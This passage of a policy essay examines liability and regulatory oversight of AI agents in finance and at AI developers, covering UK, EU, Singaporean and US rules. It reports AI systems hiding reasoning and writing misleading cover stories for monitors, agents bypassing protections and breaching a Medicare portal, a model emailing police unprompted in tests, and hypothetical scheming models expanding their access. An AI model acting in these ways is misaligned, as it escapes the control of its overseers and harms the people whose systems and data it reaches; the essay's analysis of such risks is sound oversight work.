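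The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage firms from using AI agents that do less harm than people. A firm is liable for a clerk's mistake only if she commits a wrong, and some harmful mistakes are nobody's fault. If the firm had to pay for every harmful mistake by an AI agent, it might keep the clerk even if she made twice as many. Comparing the AI agent with a competent employee would avoid this bias, because the firm would be liable for the same conduct whichever did the work. However, courts would have to decide what competence means for tasks that no employee has done, such as comparing a bill with every other bill the firm has received.

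Legal personhood would let victims sue the AI agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. An AI agent with its own assets or insurance could compensate a supplier it harmed without a long dispute over whether the developer or the deployer was at fault. Gervais and Nay reply that the law can attribute an AI agent's conduct to people and companies without giving the agent its own legal status, as it already does with electronic contracts.

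Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. If an AI agent with legal personhood but no such officeholder forged an invoice, the authorities would have nobody to question.

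If an AI agent were itself liable for harm, it would need money to pay claims, and whoever created it would have a reason to provide as little as possible. Gervais and Nay point out that several US states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If a manufacturer set up such a company to handle its invoices and gave it $10,000, a supplier that won a $500,000 claim against the company could collect only $10,000, unless a judge made the manufacturer pay the rest.

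## What regulators can see of decisions made by AI agents

Liability changes how a firm behaves only if someone outside the firm can find out what it did. Suppose a bank pays £9,500 a month for advice to a consultancy that does no work, and the consultancy's owner is the brother of an official who decides where the government keeps its deposits. Investigators might learn of this from the bank's records, an inspection, reports the bank has to file, witnesses, whistleblowers, or results that outsiders can see. Each of these channels works differently if an AI agent approved the invoices.

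### Five channels

Regulators can order a bank to hand over its records. If a clerk approved the invoices, those records are the invoices, the ledger entries and any staff emails. An AI agent can also leave behind its instructions and a list of every file it opened and every action it took, though any records the agent wrote or could edit are much weaker evidence. However, the bank may not have kept all of this. Older record-keeping rules name documents such as contracts, ledgers and letters, so a bank can in good faith be unsure whether it must keep instructions it has since replaced. Some of the records may also be on the AI supplier's computers, where the regulator cannot obtain them.

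In an inspection, officials visit a bank, read a sample of files and ask staff to demonstrate their work. British financial regulators can also make a firm pay for a report by an independent expert, known as a skilled person. AI agents allow a new kind of inspection, in which officials give a copy of the agent 500 invented invoices, for instance, and see which ones it approves. The test has to look like ordinary work. Volkswagen's engine software, exposed in 2015, detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A bank could instruct its AI agent to behave differently during tests too, so inspectors should copy the agent and its instructions from the live system themselves.

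Required reports depend on somebody noticing a problem. In Britain, staff who handle customers' money must report a transaction if they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that it involves money laundering. If only an AI agent has looked at the transaction, perhaps nobody suspects anything. A bank can have the agent pass unusual transactions to a person, which might produce more reports than before. But if the agent also drafts the reports, it may repeat in them whatever it misread about the transactions.

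People who have worked inside a firm are often the best source of information about its conduct. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. When an AI agent takes over a clerk's work, regulators lose a possible source.

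Finally, outsiders can see some results of firms' decisions. Suppliers complain about unpaid bills, and American mortgage lenders must report what happened to each application, so researchers can compare refusal rates between groups. Bias may be easier to see in these rates when an AI agent makes the decisions, because it applies the same bias to every application, whereas the differing biases of several loan officers partly cancel out in the totals. Outsiders cannot find a bribe hidden among thousands of ordinary invoices this way, because it leaves no such pattern.

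### Fewer people who know

Regulators may see less of decisions made by AI agents because fewer people know about them. Suppose eight employees know about the payments to the consultancy, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting them. The chance that at least one does is 34%. If the bank replaces six of the employees with an AI agent, that chance falls to 10%.

The two people left are probably the manager who wanted the payments and the person who set up the AI agent for him. Both have more to lose from an investigation than a junior clerk would, so they are less likely to report the payments. The calculation is rough, since employees influence each other and fear can silence a whole department, but it understates the problem because it doesn't account for this difference.

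When AI agents do work that employees would otherwise do, prosecutors lose witnesses as well as informants. They can ask a clerk under oath what her manager told her and whether he seemed worried, but an AI agent can answer those questions only from its records.

The consultancy PA Consulting warns of "accountability losing contact with execution". In the scenario it describes, AI agents make thousands of decisions faster than anyone can follow, committees receive overly positive reports, and the people formally in charge can't see enough of what is happening. A regulator who questioned those people would learn little. PA Consulting sells advice on this subject, and it is warning about what might happen, not reporting findings about particular banks.

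Some misconduct by AI agents might leave no incriminating messages. When Barclays paid about £290 million in 2012 for trying to manipulate Libor, a benchmark interest rate, much of the evidence came from messages in which traders asked colleagues for favourable figures. By contrast, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs repeatedly reacted to one another and ended up manipulating prices without communicating. An investigator could see the prices and trades, but the programs had made no agreement for the investigator to find.

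In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the police in tests where it encountered serious wrongdoing and had been told to take initiative. Few banks would want an AI agent in their accounts department to do this, because it could misread a contract and accuse an innocent supplier. A bank could instead tell the agent to report suspected wrongdoing to the compliance department. That would help if a clerk were dishonest, but not if the people who control the agent's instructions were paying a bribe.

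### Fuller records than conversations leave

The opposite argument is that human decisions were never very visible to regulators. Managers settle awkward matters by phone or in person, and bankers have long preferred private messages to the bank's own systems. Since 2021, American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep messages that staff sent through WhatsApp and similar services. An AI agent has to receive its instructions in a form that a computer can store, so a firm that keeps them can search two years of instructions in an afternoon.

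Witnesses also forget, lie or stay silent to protect their careers, and some firms pursue those who speak up. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague. Career worries don't affect what a log records, and regulators can still read it after the staff involved have moved away, provided the firm has kept it.

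An AI agent's log covers only what passes through the agent. If two managers agree over lunch to favour a consultancy, and one of them then types "treat this supplier as approved", the log records the instruction but not the conversation behind it. The agent has also replaced the clerk who might have asked why the supplier was approved. Regulators can therefore have worse evidence of why a decision was made, even when they have better records of how it was carried out.

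### Investigating a series of payments

The bank in the example paid 24 invoices of £9,500 each, or £228,000 in total. Only payments of £10,000 or more need a second manager's approval, so nobody else looked at them. Investigators want to know why the bank paid for advice it never received.

In one version of the story, clerks approved the invoices. One clerk asked for proof that the consultancy had done the work, and her manager told her by phone to pay. In the other, an AI agent approved the invoices under an instruction that invoices for advice need no proof of delivery.

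| What investigators ask | Clerks approved the invoices | An AI agent approved them |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank not insist on proof of work? | The clerk remembers asking and being told to pay | The log shows the instruction |
| Who made the exception? | She names the manager, who denies it | The version history shows the manager's login and the date |
| Did it apply to other suppliers? | She doesn't know | A search finds every payment made under it |
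| Did the manager know it was a bribe? | He told her not to put her question in an email | The log contains nothing about this |

The AI agent leaves better evidence on every question except the last. The manager can reply that requiring a delivery receipt made no sense because advice doesn't pass through a warehouse, and this may be true.

How useful an AI agent's logs are to an authority depends on what the authority has to prove. In 2009 Britain's financial regulator at the time fined the insurance broker Aon £5.25 million for weak controls over payments to overseas firms and individuals, without having to show that any payment was a bribe. In a case like that, the logs might be all the evidence the regulator needs. A prosecutor who wants to convict a manager of bribery has to prove intent, and a clerk's memory of one phone call could be more useful for that than two years of logs.

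The investigation becomes harder if nobody wrote the instruction. Suppose the AI agent began accepting invoices without proof after its developer updated the model, and the consultancy noticed that nobody queried its bills. Investigators could establish the cause by running the old and new versions on the same invoices. If the developer has withdrawn both versions, investigators may never learn whether the bank was corrupt or the update caused the change.

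Loan refusals are a better example than bribes of what regulators can learn by testing an AI agent. Suppose a bank's AI agent turns down most applicants from one district. Investigators can resubmit 1,000 refused applications with only the address changed, and if the agent now approves 300 of them, the address made a difference. They could not run that test on twelve loan officers, who would soon realise they were being tested. American law also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, and an AI agent can write "insufficient income" even if income had nothing to do with the refusal. The same test helps investigators check those reasons.

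### Named senior managers in British finance

Financial regulators have done more than most to ensure they have somebody to question. After the 2008 crisis, British politicians complained that senior bankers escaped punishment by saying they hadn't known what their staff were doing. In response, Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of her responsibilities.

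The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the regulators can act against a senior manager if she broke their code of conduct, or if she failed to take the steps they could reasonably expect of her to prevent a breach in her area. The regulators have to prove the failure. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime took effect.

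The case of TSB shows how the regime might apply to a rented AI agent. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank got enough assurance from its technology supplier before the move. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's word that its agent is ready to approve payments could be in a similar position.

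The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on November 24, 2026, applies this thinking to AI agents. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

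Most of the text concerns products for consumers. The FCA worries about AI agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments for people. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), these agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation to offer such services, whatever they call themselves. Banks should also work out how to recognise a customer's AI agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders. None of this covers internal work, such as an AI agent paying the bank's own suppliers. The important part for internal work is the general rule on responsibility, because a senior manager who must show that she understands a system has a reason to keep records of it.

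The FCA has created no new rules for this. It says it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing ones. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), a House of Commons committee criticised this "wait-and-see" approach in January 2026. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year, among other things, how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The November text provides only part of this explanation, setting out what a manager must understand but not how many payments she should check or how long to keep a prompt.

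The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, favoured keeping the regime. But the law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the review also predicted the regime would come under increasing pressure as AI moves from assisting staff to acting on its own.

So far the pressure is limited. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA, received detailed answers from 105 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results:

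| Finding | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Have AI agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Have AI agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Have AI agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Use or plan within a year to use them for sensitive tasks such as starting payments | 9% at most |

The results were weaker on how well firms knew their AI systems. Some 94% of the firms had company-wide policies or principles for AI, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously. 凤凰网 adds that just 24% said they knew their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. These figures are self-reported, so the true picture may be worse. At firms that did not claim in-depth knowledge, a senior manager may know little more about a supplier's model than the regulator questioning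 her.

### Singapore and the United States

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover AI agents. The guidelines would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI, and have each firm keep an up-to-date inventory of where it uses AI and how much harm each use could do. The inventory may be the most useful part for inspectors, because they can't ask about an AI agent they don't know exists, and in a large bank the senior managers may not know about it either.

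American guidance is looser. FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers under government supervision, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their many steps can make a result hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider tracking what agents do and deciding where a person should step in. The report created no new duties, but brokers must still supervise their business and keep records. In April 2026, the federal banking regulators revised their guidance on the risks of models but excluded generative AI and AI agents.

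Of the three approaches, the British one shows an investigator most clearly whom to ask, and the Singaporean one what to ask about. A regulator could easily combine them by putting a senior manager's name beside each entry in the inventory. Most firms outside finance have neither an approved manager nor an inventory. A pump manufacturer, for example, has no manager whom a regulator approved in advance to answer for its payments, and usually no regulator inspects those payments.

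### Personal data and the ICO's enquiries

Data protection law applies to firms in every industry. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it in Britain, has jurisdiction whenever an AI agent handles information about people, such as job applications, salaries or the bank details of a self-employed supplier.

On October 8, 2026 the ICO announced that it had made enquiries about recent tests and uses of AI agents. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the regulator contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute. In some reported cases, AI agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an AI agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

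The same day, the ICO asked companies and experts for evidence on how they deal with these problems. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document on security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and lawful processing. For each theme, the ICO sets out the difficulty, what it already expects and what it would like to know. One issue is which company counts as the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data and so carries most of the legal duties. In internal work, the controller is usually the deployer, but this is less obvious when a developer also uses the data for its own purposes, such as improving a model.

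The document is not binding, but responses to the consultation will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The consultation also shows how a regulator can learn about a practice before anything goes wrong. But firms choose whether to reply, and a firm that has lost track of its AI agents is unlikely to do so.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO power to make people attend an interview and answer questions. That power will be less useful when nobody at the firm took part in the decision.

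### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these expectations into binding law, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. They include judging whether individuals are creditworthy and screening job applicants. A firm that puts a high-risk system to work must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
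- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as the firm controls them, for at least six months.

Banks keep the logs with the other records that financial law requires. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

The oversight duty could help investigators because someone in the firm will have had the job of watching the AI agent and can later say what she saw. She won't have seen much, though, if she had only 14 seconds for each decision.

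Six months is a short time to keep logs, because investigations into bribery or discrimination often begin years after the event. By then a firm could lawfully have deleted the logs unless another law required it to keep them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a firm bases certain important decisions about them on a high-risk system. The firm has to explain the part that the system played and the main elements of the decision. It can do this even if it cannot determine why the model weighed one fact more heavily than another.

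The list of high-risk uses leaves out most office work. It covers an AI agent that refuses a person a loan, but normally not one that refuses a company a loan or pays a supplier's invoice. The bank in the bribery example would therefore have no duty under these provisions to keep the log that the investigators need, though tax, accounting and financial law would still require it to keep the invoices.

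### Identifiers, registration and licensing

Some researchers want authorities to be able to trace AI agents more directly. Kolt makes visibility one of his principles for governing them and discusses identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. Hadfield and Koh consider identity and registration systems that would link an AI agent to a person or company accountable for it. In a rough comparison with cars, an identifier is like a number plate, registration links the plate to an owner, and licensing bars anyone from driving without permission.

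An identifier on a payment might show which firm's AI agent ordered it and which model version the agent used. If one version turns out to accept forged letterheads, a regulator could then find all the banks that used it and warn them the same day. For internal work, identifying the firm adds little, because investigators already know which bank sent the money and therefore whom to ask. Identifiers are more useful when AI agents deal with strangers across the internet.

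A public register of every AI agent would be out of date at once, because an employee can create ten agents in the morning and delete them that evening. It would also expose confidential information. Competitors could see which work a firm had automated, and fraudsters could learn which agent approves payments and up to what amount. An inventory that the firm keeps and the regulator can demand, as in Singapore's proposal, avoids most of this, but a dishonest firm can leave things out.

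Licensing would let an authority examine an AI agent before a firm used it. But firms change prompts every week and developers change models every few months. If each change needed a new licence, firms would put off even changes that make the agent safer. Without that requirement, the agent in use might soon be very different from the one the authority tested. Licensing makes more sense for a few dangerous uses than for office work in general.

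All these schemes produce records about people as well as software. A log of an AI agent's instructions shows which employee gave them, when, and how often she changed her mind. An employer could use it to monitor her work in more detail than a supervisor could, and employees who know this may move their sensitive conversations elsewhere, as the bankers did by using WhatsApp. The firm can reduce the problem by keeping names separate from the rest of the log and revealing them only in an investigation.

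Somebody also has to read the records. Suppose an AI agent handles 50,000 invoices a year and makes 40 log entries for each, producing two million entries. An inspector who reads one entry every five seconds for 1,600 hours a year would get through about 1.15 million, so she would need almost two years to read one firm's invoice logs. The FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms. Sending it all their logs would make the important entries hard to find, so it makes more sense for firms to store the logs and for the regulator to ask for them after a complaint, a tip or an odd pattern.

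Regulators hope AI will help with the reading. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes sooner. The FCA speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* describes exploring AI agents as a "first responder". Software could spot 24 invoices that all fall just below an approval limit. But the FCA would then have to check its own agent's work, and if that agent runs on the same model as the bank's, it may overlook the same forged invoice that the bank's agent missed.

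## AI developers that use unreleased models internally

Researchers use the term "internal deployment" when an AI developer keeps a model for its own staff to use, whether or not it later releases the model. Outsiders cannot buy access to such a model. By contrast, a regulator that wants to test a bank's AI agent can usually buy access to the model behind it, because the developer sells the same model to many other firms.

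When an AI developer uses an unreleased model internally, it is also the deployer, so no second company tests the model before relying on it, negotiates who pays for errors or can sue when they happen. Suppose the model checks and pays the developer's server bills, and it misreads decimal commas. Only the developer's own staff are likely to notice. If a pump manufacturer rented a model with the same flaw, other customers would run into the error too, and some would complain publicly.

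The same model may also be helping to build its successor, since AI agents at companies such as OpenAI already finish many research tasks without help. A wrongly paid invoice costs the company some money, but an agent that spoils a safety test or adds bad data to a training run can leave faults in the next model, which may then do the following year's research.

The developer is better placed than the manufacturer to investigate a suspicious payment, because it can keep every version of its model and record everything the model does, then rerun the model's work on that payment years later. But outsiders see this evidence only if the company shows it to them or the law requires it to.

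### Why regulators cannot make their own copy

Hadfield and Koh trace the problem to a right that companies take for granted, the right to keep their inventions and internal information to themselves. This right rests on trade secret law, employees' duties to their employer and confidentiality agreements. The usual justification is that it protects investment by preventing competitors from simply copying what a firm has paid to discover.

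Hadfield and Koh argue that this secrecy has rarely been a problem for regulators, who can judge a car or a drug without knowing how the company made it, by testing the finished product or relying on published science. Neither method works well for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave from its training data and procedure, and developers keep both secret. Government and university laboratories cannot afford to train a copy, and smaller models that anyone can download don't behave like the largest ones. Regulators therefore need to know how a model was trained, and on what data, as well as what it produces, but the company can lawfully refuse to tell them.

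Regulators in other fields obtain confidential information under laws that already specify what companies must do, and therefore what officials may ask to see. Inspectors enter drug factories, tax authorities read accounts, and competition authorities can demand commercial documents. But governments don't yet know whether or how to regulate frontier AI, and they need the companies' information to find out.

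Hadfield and Koh draw too sharp a contrast between AI and drugs. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that American drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing, long before they have anything to sell. Volkswagen's emissions software also showed that tests of a finished car can be badly misleading. Letting regulators see inside AI developers would therefore depart less from existing practice than Hadfield and Koh suggest. Their argument is strongest for unreleased models, because regulators cannot test even the product.

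### Trade secrets, security and investment

Developers have reasonable objections to giving governments confidential information. A training method that took a year to find may fit on one page, and an official who has read it could later work for a competitor. Public records laws might also require a government to publish what it received. Kwon and Casper accept these concerns as legitimate but note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators have found ways to check companies while protecting the companies' secrets.

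Copying a model also creates a security risk. If an official takes away a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, a foreign government could steal them from one more place. Examining the model on the developer's premises would avoid that risk. Kwon and Casper also doubt that developers protect their models well enough on their own, because isolating computers and monitoring staff slow the work down while competitors catch up. An inspection could reveal gaps in a developer's security.

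The effect on investment is harder to assess. Hadfield and Koh note that economists have careful accounts of the costs and benefits of patents and copyright, but no equally robust account for trade secrets. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $400 million on a training method that will earn it $1 billion if competitors don't learn of it. If inspections add a 2% chance of a leak that would wipe out the $1 billion, the expected loss is $20 million and the investment is still very profitable. The project would become unprofitable only if the chance of a leak reached about 60%. Inspections would deter barely profitable projects first, but they would deter large ones only if leaks were common.

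### How internal use differs from a product

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early report on the subject from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, predicts that developers will use the most capable AI systems internally first and may never release some of them. AI researchers are the scarcest labour an AI company has. If a model can do their work, it helps to build a better model, which can do more of it. A company that gains a lead this way might benefit more from keeping the model for its own use than from renting it to competitors.

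Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. The first is that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, could gain access to more and more of the company's computers while helping to build its successors. The second is that a company whose AI improved very quickly could gain enough power to threaten democratic government before anyone outside noticed. Both dangers are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal deployment.

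Nine months later, Kwon and Casper compared internal and external use in more detail:

| | Model sold to customers | Model used only inside |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training and filters block harmful requests | Often fewer; some versions comply with any request |
| Access | Customers use a limited, logged interface | Staff can change its instructions and tools, and it can direct other AI systems |
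| Work | Serves customers, with little access to sensitive systems | Can write the company's code, start training runs and analyse private data |
| Changes | Customers want stable versions | Staff can retrain or copy it at any time |
| Outside signs of trouble | Complaints, independent tests, press reports | None, unless the company or an employee speaks |

The difference in access has narrowed, because customers now let rented AI agents alter live databases and pay bills. The table's last row also overstates the difference, because an internal model can damage someone else's computers, and its developer may publish what it achieves. A listed company such as Anthropic must also tell investors about material risks. But regulators still do not get the steady supply of complaints and independent tests that a product on sale produces.

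### What California requires

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. They found that in most of them, a court could read "deploy" broadly enough to include use inside a company. Five months later, the California Legislature ruled out that reading in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. The law deals with internal use separately.

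SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how they review their risk assessments before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally".

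The law doesn't define "extensively", so the developer decides for itself when the review is due. Suppose five engineers try an unreleased model on a few invoices in March, and by June the accounts department relies on it for half of its bills. Kwon and Casper point out that such a gradual change has no clear day on which testing became use.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the statute lets the developer set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, and the office does not receive the test data behind them, so it has little means of checking them. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

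Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the report must state whether internal use was involved. A critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, a theft of model weights or loss of control that injures or kills someone, or certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The threshold is high enough that a developer would not normally have to report an unreleased model paying $5 million to a forger.

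According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from California's in several ways that matter for internal use:

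- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
- A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the state office's agreement.
- Large developers must register, renew the registration every two years and share the cost of the office that oversees them.
- Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

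A regulator can demand documents only from a company that the law covers, but whether the law covers it depends on facts that only the company knows, such as how much computing it used. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular, and registration partly solves it. The problem is limited because a company that has $500 million in revenue and trains frontier models is hard to overlook. However, a regulator could much more easily miss the company's unreleased models, because the company has to give its owners, addresses and contacts on the registration form but not a list of its models.

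New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported the first appointment to the state's AI oversight office in September. By mid-November the office had opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

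### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission could start fining those developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is far larger than the American fines, but it is less clear how the EU's duties apply to internal use.

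The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but its duties for models refer to placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper therefore think the duties reach most models in internal use, because staff normally connect a model to tools before giving it real work.

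The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A model used only to pay for servers might qualify. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk, which include the largest ones, should always be subject to the duties. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, and no court has settled the question. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this doesn't cover a model that speeds up work on commercial products.

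A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. They must also write a general safety framework and a detailed report on each model they place on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators would mostly see only the general framework for a model used internally. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the developer must also write the detailed report.

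Under the code, a developer must update its report when a model's abilities change materially, but the developer judges what is material. If it retrains an internal model 40 times and each round makes the model 1% better at some dangerous task, no single change seems important, but the model ends up about 49% better. The American laws have a similar weakness, because developers write their own criteria for when a changed model needs a new disclosure.

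### Models that employees consider too dangerous to release

More than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, November 24, 2026). According to the report, some of the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

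OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

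The public learned about these models from company announcements and then from employees who anonymously described the risks to a reporter. The companies announced some of the models' achievements, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Neither source lets outsiders check how dangerous the models are. Mills also doesn't describe what work the models do each day or what they can access inside the companies, which a regulator of internal use would most need to know.

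The American laws give developers an odd incentive to use risky models internally rather than release them. A developer must publish a report on a model's risks when it releases the model, but not if it decides the model is too dangerous to release and uses it internally instead. The state then receives a confidential summary, and the public may learn nothing about the models that worry employees most.

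Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In California, such deception counts as a critical safety incident only if it undermines the developer's controls, shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A cover story during everyday research might qualify. But the developer is the first to judge whether it does, and the state is unlikely to hear about cases the developer considers harmless.

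### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

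The case shows that an AI agent can affect people who never chose to use it, and that the owner of the affected system may not know for months. Many countries require an organisation to report a breach of the personal data it holds, but it cannot report a breach it hasn't noticed. The company running the AI agent may be the only one with a clear record of what happened.

The three-month gap does not by itself show concealment. A company may take weeks to find one improper action among millions of log entries, or it may find the action at once and wait to disclose it. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI's staff first saw the relevant entries.

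California's law might not have helped Australia. A breach with minor effects falls far below its thresholds, unless the AI agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk. Even a reportable incident would have gone to California officials, who may pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies, and the statute doesn't require anyone to tell the owner of the affected system. A rule requiring developers to promptly notify the owner of any system their AI agent enters would have been more useful to Australia than a report about catastrophic risk.

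### Who may talk to outside evaluators

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

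The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni had previously co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which recommends sharing critical safety information with selected outsiders.

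Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher whose job includes talking to METR could still send it something that company policy forbids. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened without knowing what the three disclosed and what the policy allowed. The dispute shows how much outside evaluation depends on the company's permission. An evaluator needs staff to explain which tests failed and what the written results leave out, and those staff may now be more cautious.

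SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague who also works on these risks and has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A routine conversation about a disappointing test would not be protected.

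The protection is strong where it applies. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The California legislature could add approved evaluators to the list and let companies require them to keep trade secrets confidential. Evaluators already sign confidentiality agreements, which helps answer the objection developers would probably raise, that routine technical discussions would then reach more people. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

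### Disclosure, reports, inspectors and audits

Governments can require reports or outside audits, station inspectors inside the companies, or rely on what developers choose to publish. Suppose an unreleased model in a developer's accounts department changes 30 delivery records to match invoices for servers. The sums are small, but the company's research staff would want to know whether the model also alters safety test results.

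| Method | What officials would probably learn |
|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever the company decides to publish |
| Required incident reports | Nothing, because the harm is far below the threshold |
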